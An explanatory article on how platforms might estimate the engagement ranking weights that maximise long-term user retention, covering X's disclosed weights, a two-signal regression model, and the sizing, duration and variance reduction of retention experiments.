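# Estimating the Ranking Weights That Maximise Long-Term User Retention: Experiments, Observational Data and Their Limits

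## Ranking weights, retention and why platforms want to connect them

Social media feeds, video home pages and similar services select a few dozen items for each user from thousands or millions and rank them. Most large platforms base the ranking on engagement predictions, which are a model's estimates of how likely the user is to click on an item, reply to it, share it and so on. A formula multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, called its ranking weight, and adds up the results to give the item a score. The weights determine how much a likely reply counts relative to a likely click. The company chooses the weights, and would usually like the ones that keep the most people coming back over months and years. There is no generally accepted method for finding those weights.

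### From candidate items to a ranked feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has made much of its ranking system public. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026) describes a sequence that most of the industry shares. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that a retrieval model finds elsewhere. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A neural network then estimates, for every remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. The system combines the estimates into

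score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)),

sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. This weighted sum is the value model. The code X released in August 2026 has grown to about sixty predictions. On the reading in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a few thousand posts enter the process at each request and 35 reach the screen.

Two posts are enough to show what a weight does. Here, pClick is the predicted probability of a click, pReply is the predicted probability of a reply, and the click weight is fixed at 1.

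| | pClick | pReply | Score with reply weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.01*w* |
| Item B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 + 0.03*w* |

At a reply weight of 2, A leads by 0.32 to 0.26. At 5 the two tie on 0.35, and above 5 B ranks first, even though the posts and the user are the same. Only the ratio of the weights affects the order, since doubling both weights would double both scores. A real request involves thousands of candidates, so a modest change in one weight can reverse the order of many such pairs and give the user a noticeably different feed.

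*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes hundreds of adjustments that platforms make in addition to the sum, for things like media type, the tie between user and author, and signs of spam. X, for example, cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5 per cent and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. The effect of a reply weight on retention may depend on these other rules, so the same weight could have a different effect on another platform or after a redesign.

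### What it means to maximise retention

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a daylong workshop with 18 participants, mostly from seven large platforms and three universities. They define retention as a user-level metric of the active choice to use the platform, such as daily active users, monthly active users or sessions. Engagement is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. A quality score, such as a spam or informativeness score, is attached to the item regardless of who is looking at it, and has a clear good or bad direction.

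They also separate four levels at which a company can have an objective.

| Level | What it is | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline") | An aggregate target for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue |
| Holdout goal ("holdback") | A team's target over 6 to 12 months, which it measures against users who did not get the new features | Change in daily active users, impressions or quality |
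| Launch metric | The result of a one- or two-week experiment that informs whether a feature ships | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Value function | The terms inside the ranking formula | pClick, predicted quality |

"The platform maximises retention" could be a claim about almost any of these rows. The estimation problem connects the bottom row to the top one, because the platform wants to find the weights in its value function that maximise long-run retention, a company goal. The formula does not include retention, and the launch metrics, which engineers look at most often, usually cover a week or two.

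### Engagement as a means

A year before the workshop paper, its lead author, Tom Cunningham, wrote that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a substantial amount of engagement to get more of it. In his view, they would also accept a short-term loss of daily users if someone could show with confidence that it would lead to more later. This is largely an insider's judgement, but he offers one piece of outside evidence. Most publicly traded platforms report a single non-financial metric in their quarterly earnings, the number of active users, and he knows of none that reports total engagement. The priority is hard to see from day to day because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction. Individual teams also often have short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

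The ranking formula scores one item at a time, so including retention directly would require each item's retentiveness, the causal effect of showing that item to that user on whether the user keeps coming back. Nobody observes this effect. When a user scrolls past 200 posts on Monday and returns on Tuesday, the platform records whether the user clicked on each post, but only one fact about retention, with no indication of which posts, if any, contributed to the return. A model can therefore learn to predict engagement instead. Engagement is a fair stand-in for retention because, in long experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds come back more than users whose feeds run roughly newest first.

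Engagement is still only a proxy for retention, and some kinds of engagement are better proxies than others. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but the company reported that retention rose in the long term. A click reflects the appeal of a title and thumbnail, before the viewer knows whether the video is any good.

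Cunningham argues that when one user likes or comments, the platform becomes more valuable to other users. Engagement therefore indirectly affects other users' retention, and a comparison between two groups of users can miss this effect. For that reason, platforms will generally accept slightly lower retention as measured in an experiment in return for more engagement.

### Weights that platforms have disclosed

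In the spring of 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Twitter changed the weights so often that it stored them separately from the source code, and it had already updated the public file once by the time he wrote. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the early version. In the revised list, published in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, a reply is worth 13.5 retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* adds the weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, and PostEverywhere, which sells social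 media software, quotes the negative weights.

X's May 2026 documentation gives the formula without numbers. The working weights followed on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) listed them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, written for a Russian technology site.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 (revised) | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
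| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | – |
| Click on the post | – | 0.4 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one term with block and mute) | −43.2 |
| Block / mute the author | see above | −31.2 / −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A dash means these accounts give no figure. In August, X weighted replies 12.5 times as heavily as clicks (5 versus 0.4), so item B would have ranked above item A.

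According to Twitter's own account, which *Engagement Weight Calculator* reproduces, the company first set the weights so that each term contributed a nearly equal amount to the average score. This makes each weight roughly inversely proportional to how common the action is. If users like one post in 50 and reply to one in 1,000, the rule gives replies 20 times the weight of likes, even if replies have no effect on retention. So although the table gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, that ratio doesn't show how much more a reply matters for retention.

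The 2026 weights, which multiply predicted probabilities rather than counts, follow some of the same logic. Readers of the August release divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note explaining that the weights apply to probabilities and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term, even though its coefficient is 468 times as large.

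After the equal-contribution start, Twitter adjusted its weights periodically "to optimize for platform metrics", without specifying which metrics or how. The adjustments have continued. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of the release of early December 2026, Mick tracks the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August through −47.52, −52.272 and −53.07 to −55.72. Mick also lists weights of 0.708 for likes and 0.274 for clicks. The first two steps in the "not interested" series are each exactly 10 per cent and the last is 5 per cent, which looks more like manual adjustment than the output of an optimiser, though that is a guess from the numbers alone.

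In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained one change to the ranking weights. He said angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. In a statement in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he described a "15x boost" to the reply prediction on friends' posts and credited it with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which multiplies the reply weight by four. Bier justified the change by the kind of content people saw and did not mention retention.

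Other companies choose their weights more systematically. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) gives Google and LinkedIn as examples of firms that let an algorithm choose the weights to optimise a single overriding metric such as retention. Facebook personalises its weights to each user.

None of this lets an outsider infer a weight's effect from its value. Narayanan gives the example of Twitter, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The gain in reach could have been smaller or larger than that, depending on how users and the algorithm reacted to each other, and only Twitter could know, if it had run the experiment. In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group convened by the institute asks platforms to disclose their weights and the metrics they use to measure long-term user value.

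### The case for "active" engagements

The workshop participants agreed that "active" engagements deserve larger weights if the aim is retention. They considered time spent on an item more informative than just knowing that the user saw it. They considered actions that take more effort more valuable, so a long comment ranks above a short one and a repost with text above one without. They also valued actions that show intent, such as bookmarking an item, following its author or registering for an event. By "more valuable" they meant having a larger weight in the set that maximises retention.

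The evidence for this is thin. It comes mostly from participants' experience inside their companies. The only public evidence that Cunningham and colleagues list is YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to watch time, which has no bearing on comments or bookmarks. Some of X's weights fit the claim. The August code gives zero weight to the yes-or-no prediction that a user will pause on a post but 0.004 to each predicted second, and it gives a quote post five times the weight of a plain repost. But Mick puts the weight on bookmarks at zero, and bookmarking was one of the participants' examples of high intent. Even the weights that fit are weak evidence, because effortful actions also tend to be rare, and rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the sum.

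The rule is a sensible starting guess. It suggests that B's extra chance of a reply should count for more than A's extra chance of a click, but it doesn't specify how much more, and the order of the two posts depends on whether the right weight is above or below 5.

### Two sources of evidence, each with a defect

To estimate which ranking weights maximise long-term retention, a platform can run experiments or analyse its logs. Cunningham and colleagues call this a challenging statistical problem on which "there is no consensus on the best practice", and they find a serious difficulty with each method.

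In an experiment, the platform randomly assigns users to weight sets, so the groups differ only in their weights and by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance leaves in the estimate, halves only when the number of users quadruples. Comparing weight sets on long-term retention therefore takes many large, long experiments, and a platform can explore only a small part of the weight space. For the fifteen predictions in X's May documentation, fixing one weight at 1 and allowing just three values for each of the others gives 4,782,969 weight sets. A platform does not have to test them all if retention varies smoothly between similar sets, but it has to assume that or something similar about the sets it doesn't test.

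Logs of ordinary use contain vastly more data, so the standard errors are small. But the estimates are confounded when some unmeasured factor influences both engagement and retention. A person whose friends are all on the platform replies more and also comes back more, and the logs would look the same if the replies had caused the returns. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the bias to unobserved differences between users and between sessions, and consider it difficult to remove credibly. More data shrinks the standard error but does not reduce the bias. If the logs yield a reply weight of 8 with a standard error of 0.1, but the weight that would maximise retention is 3, the platform would confidently rank B above A and would put every such pair in the wrong order.

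## Defining the weight set to be estimated

"The weights that maximise retention" can mean two different things, and a method that estimates one does not always estimate the other.

Write *w* for a weight set. The response surface V(*w*) is the average retention the platform would get if it ranked everyone's feed with *w*, measured, for example, as days active over the next six months. The platform wants the weight set that maximises V(*w*). Each arm of an experiment estimates V(*w*) for one weight set.

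The other quantity is a set of regression coefficients across items. They would come from a table of every candidate item for every user, with the engagement predictions in the first columns and the item's retentiveness in the last. Regressing the last column on the others would give a coefficient for each prediction. The reply coefficient, for instance, would be the average difference in retentiveness between items that differ only in their predicted chance of a reply. Nobody can fill in the last column, but analysts who work from logs are in effect trying to estimate these coefficients and use them as ranking weights.

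### When the regression finds the top of the surface

Suppose that a user's retention is a baseline plus the sum of the retentiveness of every item the user sees, and that every feed has the same number of items, say 35. The platform then maximises expected retention by showing the 35 items with the highest expected retentiveness given their predictions. If that expectation is a linear function of the predictions, scoring items with the regression coefficients selects those 35. No other rule based on the same predictions can do better, so the coefficients maximise V. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham makes all three assumptions and flags the first two as simplifications.

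Repetition violates the first assumption. *CIRS* (2022) reports that, among 7,176 users of a video platform, satisfaction with an item fell as recent recommendations included more similar items and as the gap between similar items shortened. The study measured satisfaction by how much of each video people watched and how long they stayed in the comments, so it is evidence about enjoyment more than about whether people come back. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) presents a model in which a song loses value with each consecutive play and recovers after a break.

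Evidence from Pinterest, where users browse and save images, bears more directly on retention. In *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home feed* (2026), He, He and colleagues report that removing the component that keeps the feed varied increased saves on the first day, but the effect had turned negative by the second week.

Weights alone can't stop near-duplicates from filling a feed. For example, a feed might have two slots and four candidates: two nearly identical cooking videos and two nearly identical news clips. The first cooking video a user sees is worth 3 and the second 1. The first news clip is worth 2 and the second nothing. One of each would be worth 5, but a weighted sum gives nearly identical items nearly equal scores, so it fills the feed with both videos (4) or both clips (2). Platforms therefore apply a diversity rule after scoring, and V(*w*) is the retention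 that *w* produces together with that rule, which the item regression leaves out.

The assumption that users view a fixed number of items is also doubtful, since people who like a feed scroll further. If one weight set leads users to view 100 items with an average retentiveness of 0.020, the total is 2.0. If another leads them to view 120 items with an average of 0.018, the total is 2.16, so the second set is better despite its lower average. Cunningham acknowledges this tension and suggests reading the other outcomes in the model as short-run effects, or as rates per item viewed.

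A post's value may also not rise linearly with the predicted chance of a reply. A post with a moderate chance may start a pleasant conversation, while one with a very high chance may be ragebait, so a fixed weight on that chance would give the wrong value for both. The best weights would then depend mostly on posts near the feed's cut-off, because a small change in weights moves only those posts in or out of the feed.

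V reflects all of this by definition, along with any effect on the people who wrote the posts. So where the two quantities differ, V is the one to maximise. The regression is a shortcut to it that works under certain conditions.

### Only the ratios matter

Doubling every weight leaves the order of items unchanged, so V has the same value at *w* and at 2*w*. This means *d* weights have only *d* − 1 free dimensions, or 14 for the fifteen predictions in X's May documentation. An analyst must fix the scale by convention to get a unique answer. *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) sets the first weight to 1. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. *GRADE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for the Chinese video app Kuaishou, uses non-negative weights that add up to 1.

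Setting the click weight to 1 assumes that clicks deserve a positive weight. Requiring non-negative weights rules out penalties such as X's for blocks and reports, unless the platform replaces the action with its opposite, as Milli and colleagues suggest, for example by using the probability that the user will not report the post. Rescaling all the weights can also change the ranking if the platform adds a fixed bonus to some scores, because doubling the weights would halve the bonus's relative size.

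Adding the same constant to all of a user's scores doesn't change the order of their posts either. The intercept of the regression therefore doesn't affect which post should come first, and neither does a loyal user's high baseline retention.

### A model with two signals

With two signals, Cunningham gives an exact formula for the regression weights. Let *e* be an item's predicted engagement, *q* its predicted quality and *r* its retentiveness. Measure each in standard deviations from its mean, so that all three have mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that they are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Three covariances then describe everything:

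- *a*, between engagement and retentiveness
- *b*, between quality and retentiveness
- *c*, between engagement and quality

Under joint normality, expected retentiveness is linear in the signals:

E[*r* | *e*, *q*] = α*e* + β*q*

The remainder, *r* − α*e* − β*q*, has zero covariance with both signals. Taking the covariance of *r* with *e*, and then with *q*, gives two equations:

*a* = α + β*c*

*b* = α*c* + β

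Substituting α = *a* − β*c* into the second equation yields β, and α follows in the same way:

α = (*a* − *bc*) / (1 − *c*²)

β = (*b* − *ac*) / (1 − *c*²)

If *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = −0.3, so that engaging items tend to be of lower quality, then α = 0.36/0.91, or about 0.40, and β = 0.29/0.91, or about 0.32. Only the ratio of β to α affects the ranking, so the platform should rank by *e* + 0.81*q*. An item one standard deviation less engaging than another needs about 1.24 standard deviations more quality to be equally retentive.

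Using only the covariances with retentiveness would give a ratio of 0.2 to 0.3, or 0.67. That understates the importance of quality, because high-quality items also tend to be less engaging, which hides some of their benefit. Changing *c* while holding *a* and *b* fixed shows how much this relationship matters.

| Covariance of engagement and quality (*c*) | Engagement weight (α) | Quality weight (β) | Ratio β/α |
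|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

In the last row, quality has a positive covariance with retentiveness but should still get a slightly negative weight, because engagement already contains the same information.

To apply these weights to raw predictions, the platform has to divide each one by the standard deviation of its prediction. If predicted replies vary a tenth as much as predicted likes, equal standardised weights give replies ten times the raw weight of likes. The platform also has to calculate *c* from all the candidates, not just the items users saw. Cunningham points out that a ranking that penalises low quality shows a low-quality item only if it is very engaging, which makes quality and engagement negatively correlated among the items shown even when they are not among the candidates.

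With more signals, the weights are the inverse of the predictions' covariance matrix times the vector of the predictions' covariances with retentiveness. Milli and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for a different target, the probability that the item a user would value more on reflection ranks first, so the two sets of weights aren't interchangeable.

### What changing one weight reveals

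Suppose the platform ranks by *e* + *wq*, where *w* is now just the quality weight, and shows a fixed share of the candidates. The average retentiveness of the items users see is

*k*(*a* + *bw*) / √(1 + *w*² + 2*cw*)

where *k* depends only on the share. The fraction is the covariance of retentiveness with the score, divided by the score's standard deviation. Cunningham derives the equivalent expression for totals of likes, comments and other actions. Here it gives the response surface in one dimension.

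At *w* = 0 the feed is ranked by engagement alone and the expression equals *ka*, compared with zero for an unranked feed. If ranking by engagement raises retention, *a* must be positive. Cunningham puts the long-run gain from ranked feeds over chronological ones at 1 to 9 per cent of daily active users. The ranked feeds in such experiments also use many terms besides engagement, so the experiments are better evidence for the sign of *a* than for its size.

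Next, the platform adds a small weight on quality. The slope of the surface at *w* = 0 is *k*(*b* − *ac*), so the experiment shows the sign of *b* − *ac*, which is also the sign of β. It does not show the sign of *b*. For example, if *b* = 0 and *c* = −0.3, the small quality weight would still raise retention, although quality alone would not predict which items are retentive.

From these two results, Cunningham infers that engagement and quality both deserve positive weights. The conclusion about engagement needs more evidence. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, both experiments would show gains, yet *a* − *bc* is −0.35 and engagement deserves a negative weight. The platform could settle the matter by raising the quality weight until retention starts to fall. At any *w*, the slope has the sign of

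(*b* − *ac*) − *w*(*a* − *bc*)

which can turn from positive to negative as *w* rises only if *a* − *bc* is positive. It turns at the best ratio. In the example it is 0.11 at a quality weight of 0.5 and −0.07 at 1, so an experiment that nudges the weight up from either point shows which way the top lies.

The platform can calculate *c* from its own predictions, so within the model two measurements are enough to find the ratio that maximises retention. Suppose ranking by engagement raises retention by 3 per cent over an unranked feed, and the initial slope is 2.9 percentage points per unit of quality weight. Then *b*/*a* − *c* is 2.9/3, or 0.967, so *b*/*a* is 0.667 and the best ratio is again 0.81. In practice both measurements would contain error, and the accuracy of the answer would also depend on how well the assumptions of additivity, fixed length and normality held.

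### Choices that move the top

V also depends on what the platform counts as retention, over what period and for whom. Cunningham (2023), in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation*, lists ill-defined outcomes as one reason that projects to tune such parameters fail.

If a change in weights leads people who visited once a week to visit twice, daily active users rise but weekly active users stay the same. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, track daily, weekly and monthly active users at Pinterest, but choose their signals using a narrower outcome, which is whether people who were active at most one day in each of the previous two weeks were then active at least three days in each of the next two. About 4 per cent of the low-activity group increased their activity this much. A signal that predicts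 this increase may not predict whether daily visitors will stay.

The time horizon can reverse the sign of a weight. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues recount that the group's activity was higher after one month, with impressions up about 0.4 per cent, but lower after two years. A team that stopped at one month would have concluded that the quality weights were too high. Similarly, when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. These are measures of activity, not strictly of retention.

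Different rates of fading would produce such a reversal. Cunningham shows that if an effect shrinks by a constant factor *f* each day, a permanent change in ranking eventually has 1/(1 − *f*) times its first-day effect. Suppose a unit of engagement adds 1 on the first day with *f* = 0.5, and a unit of quality adds 0.3 with *f* = 0.9. Based on first-day effects, quality should get 0.3 times the weight of engagement. In the long run, the effects total 2 for engagement and 3 for quality, so quality should get 1.5 times the weight.

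V is an average, so it also depends on the mix of users. Pinterest added a penalty for Pins that a user was likely to open and abandon within a second. The home feed's overall metrics improved, but when Wang and colleagues measured for longer, they found retention trending down among less frequent users. They cut the threshold to half a second for that group and retuned the weights, after which the trends were positive for both groups. It is unclear how common such differences are. Several platforms at the workshop often saw frequent and occasional users respond very differently, while others rarely did. New users who leave because of a weight set drop out of any average over people who are still active, so the platform has to fix the population when the experiment begins.

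Finally, the platform can look for one global weight set or for many. Hong and colleagues argue that no single set suits a shopper who browses first and buys later, and their system chooses weights from the user's history and current search. It raised orders in Kuaishou's marketplace by 1.568 per cent, but this does not show whether it improved retention. Personal weights cannot lower the highest attainable V, since every user could still get the global set, but they give the platform more parameters to estimate. With fifteen predictions, one set has 14 free dimensions and separate sets for four groups of users have 56. The same holds for separate feeds, where a gain on one can also come at another's expense. For example, Pinterest's first version of the penalty reduced engagement elsewhere in the app.

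### A flat top

If ranking by engagement alone is worth 3 per cent, the two-signal example gives these gains over an unranked feed:

| Quality weight (engagement = 1) | Gain in retention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00% |
| 0.5 | 4.10% |
| 0.67 | 4.24% |
| 0.81 (best) | 4.27% |
| 1 | 4.23% |
| 1.5 | 3.91% |
| 2 | 3.59% |

Raising the quality weight from zero to 0.5 adds 1.1 percentage points of retention, and moving from 0.5 to the best weight adds only 0.17. The retention curve is flat at its peak, so near the peak the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the weight. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter, but an experiment that directly compares the weight with the best one then needs about 16 times as many users to detect the difference.

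Strong correlation between predictions makes retention even less sensitive to the exact weights. If the posts people are likely to like are nearly always the ones they are likely to repost, shifting weight between the two barely changes the feed. Cunningham calls such a trade-off "tight". Two teams could then report very different weights that perform equally well, so it is more useful to compare how much retention each set loses than to compare the weights themselves.

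Cunningham sees a practical benefit in this, because a platform whose weights are already close to the best can move some users slightly away from them with little loss. On a service with 500 million daily users, however, the difference of 0.03 percentage points between weights of 0.67 and 0.81 is about 150,000 people a day. The flat part is also narrow, so getting the sign wrong would lose much more. A quality weight of −0.5 would cut the gain to 1.6 per cent, roughly half the gain from engagement alone.

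## Sizing and timing an experiment that measures retention

The simplest way to learn about the response surface is to compare two points on it. The platform randomly assigns some users to a new weight set and others to the current one, keeps them there throughout, and compares how many in each group come back. Because assignment is random, the difference in retention estimates V(new) − V(current) without any theory of why people return.

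The estimate applies only to the users who entered the test and the days it ran. It leaves out effects that pass from one user to another. It also applies to the weight set as a whole, so if the new set has a higher reply weight and a lower like weight, the test doesn't show which change mattered.

### How many users it takes

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of users in each of two equal arms:

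n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome between users and δ is the smallest difference the platform wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the weight sets are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ.

Next-day retention is a yes-or-no outcome, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of users who return. If 60 per cent return, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A relative improvement of 0.1 per cent would raise retention from 60 to 60.06 per cent, so δ is 0.0006 and

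n ≈ 16 × 0.24 / 0.0006² ≈ 10.7 million users per arm.

| Relative effect on 60% retention | δ (percentage points) | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 107,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 427,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 10.7 million |
| 0.05% | 0.03 | 42.7 million |

The response surface is nearly flat around its maximum, so distinguishing the best weights from nearby ones requires a very large sample. In the earlier two-signal example, if 60 per cent of users return when the feed is unranked, an experiment would need about 66,000 users per arm to distinguish the best quality weight, 0.81, from zero, and about 120 million per arm to distinguish it from 0.67.

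Even with 10.7 million users per arm, the measurement is rough. If the estimate were 0.06 points, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.10. The platform could be fairly sure that the new weights are better, but not how much better, which it would need to know to fit a curve through several weight sets.

The rule also assumes independent observations, and two visits by the same person are not independent. In a small worked example by Zhou and his co-authors, treating sessions as independent gives a required sample of 1,440 sessions, while the correct calculation gives 949 users with about 3,986 sessions between them. They also describe a real test that would run for one week under the simple formula and four weeks under the corrected one.

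### Why extra days add little precision

It would be natural to expect a longer test to make up for a smaller one. For retention it mostly doesn't, because the same people keep coming back and each new day repeats much of what the platform already knew about them. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, model this with a single number ρ, the correlation between a user's outcomes on two different days. After T days, the width of the confidence interval relative to its width after one day is

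√(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

With ρ = 0, the interval's width shrinks as 1/√T, so a two-week test has an interval 73 per cent narrower than a one-day test. Across 500 YouTube experiments, the interval for daily active users narrowed by only 24 per cent in two weeks. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.55, at which no test, however long, could narrow the interval by more than 26 per cent. Fourteen days of data then give about the same precision as one day of data from 1.7 times as many users.

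Drawing a fresh random set of users each day would restore the faster rate, but this design is of little use for measuring retention. A user might get the new weights one day and the old ones the next, so the experiment can't measure the effect of months on the new weights.

### Using data from before the test

Most of the noise in retention comes from lasting differences between people, and the platform can measure many of those before the test begins. The usual method is CUPED, short for "Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data". Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, set out the calculation. Let Y be a user's activity during the test and X the same user's activity beforehand. The platform replaces each arm's average of Y with

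average Y − θ × (the arm's average X − the overall average X)

If one arm happens to contain more people who were already active, the second term removes the advantage this gives the arm. The best θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Using this θ multiplies the variance of the arm's average by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X and Y, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of users needed.

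Li and Yu also derive r from ρ and the lengths of the two periods. Putting ρ = 0.55 into their formulas gives these requirements for the 0.1 per cent effect:

| Outcome | No earlier data | With 14 days of earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| One day's retention | 10.7 million per arm | 5.1 million |
| Average over 14 days | 6.2 million | 0.67 million |

The last figure is a best case because it assumes that each user's habits stay fixed apart from independent daily noise. In practice, users take holidays, change jobs and lose interest. The correlation with earlier data probably weakens further when the outcome is retention six months later, and new users have no earlier data.

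Savings in practice have been smaller. *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (Baweja, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) tested several adjustments on one-day retention at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, using 13 past comparisons with known winners. The best adjustment, which used predictions from decision trees, reached the same confidence with 30 per cent fewer data points. That would reduce 10.7 million users to about 7.5 million.

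Adjusting for plain pre-experiment metrics cut the variance by more than the trees did, 72 per cent against 46 per cent, but made the results less significant because the estimated effects shrank even more. Baweja and colleagues attribute this to a known bias that multiplies the effect by 1 − k/N, for k adjustment variables and N users. With a handful of variables and millions of users, that bias should be negligible. A more plausible explanation, which they do not test, is that comparisons with conclusive results tend to be ones in which chance exaggerated the winner's advantage, and a good adjustment removes that exaggeration. If so, the plain metrics may have been working as intended.

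Adjustment can also cause too many false alarms when a test has several arms, as tests of weight sets often do. Zhang and colleagues compared two arms of a three-arm test on real data from ByteDance. Averaging X over only those two arms raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5 per cent to between 9 and 18 per cent, depending on the size of the third arm. Averaging X over all three arms corrected the false-alarm rate and gave the test more power.

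### Waiting for the effect to appear

Li and Yu's formula assumes that the treatment effect is the same every day. The effect of a ranking change usually varies over time, which is the main reason to run long tests.

Some effects fade as the novelty wears off, while others build up as users learn what to expect. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people at first rewrote their queries more often to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A feed could lose users in the same way, since repeated disappointing visits might break a habit that a single one seldom would.

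*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on these patterns from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In a Pinterest test that ran for over a year, a badge raised daily active users by 7 per cent at first but by only 2.5 per cent later. At YouTube, a more varied home page increased the number of daily viewers, and the gain kept growing during a test of more than four months. Participants estimated that changes to content ranking on social media take around a month to produce half of their long-run effect on daily active users (the effect's "half-life").

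That half-life greatly changes the power calculation. Suppose the effect approaches its long-run level exponentially, which is a convenient assumption and not something the workshop established. A new weight set that will eventually raise retention by 0.1 per cent then has a much smaller effect in its first weeks:

| Day of measurement | Share of long-run effect | Users per arm, no variance reduction |
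|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 480 million |
| 14 | 28% | 140 million |
| 30 | 50% | 43 million |
| 90 | 88% | 14 million |
| 180 | 98% | 11 million |

So a longer test helps, but mostly by making the effect larger. Tests usually run for much less than 90 days. In a survey of 13 organisations that Sigerson and colleagues cite, most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

If every weight's effect grew at the same rate, a short test would shrink all the differences between weight sets in proportion and, apart from noise, still rank them correctly. When the rates differ, the best weights change with the length of the test. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta experiment that tuned the system for gathering candidate items, in which the best of three arms on the first day was not the best a week later.

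The mix of users changes during a test as well. People usually enter when they first open the app after the test starts, so heavy users enter first. On a service where half the users visit daily and half visit once a week, seven in eight of the first day's entrants are daily visitors. If the new weights raise retention by 0.2 points for daily visitors and lower it by 0.2 points for weekly ones, the first day's entrants show an average gain of 0.15 points. After a week everyone has entered and the average is zero. People who stay away for the whole test never enter, though they may matter a great deal to a platform that wants to win them back.

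### Documented reversals

In a few published cases, the effect changed sign over time. The best known is Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout", the group described earlier whose formula had fewer quality terms. Its activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the most important missing terms were those against clickbait and "adsfarm" pages, which exist mainly to show advertisements. Both kinds of content depend on clicks that readers later regret, so a delayed loss makes sense.

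YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had the opposite pattern, an early loss of watch time followed by a gain. Facebook saw a similar pattern when it tested sending one group only the notifications it judged relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that the group spent less time on the service at first, but more than the control group after a year.

These cases are much better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. The public accounts give no standard errors. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and YouTube's figures from an executive's account in a 2017 business book. The accounts also don't show when the sign changed in the Facebook holdout, which could have been in the second month or the second year.

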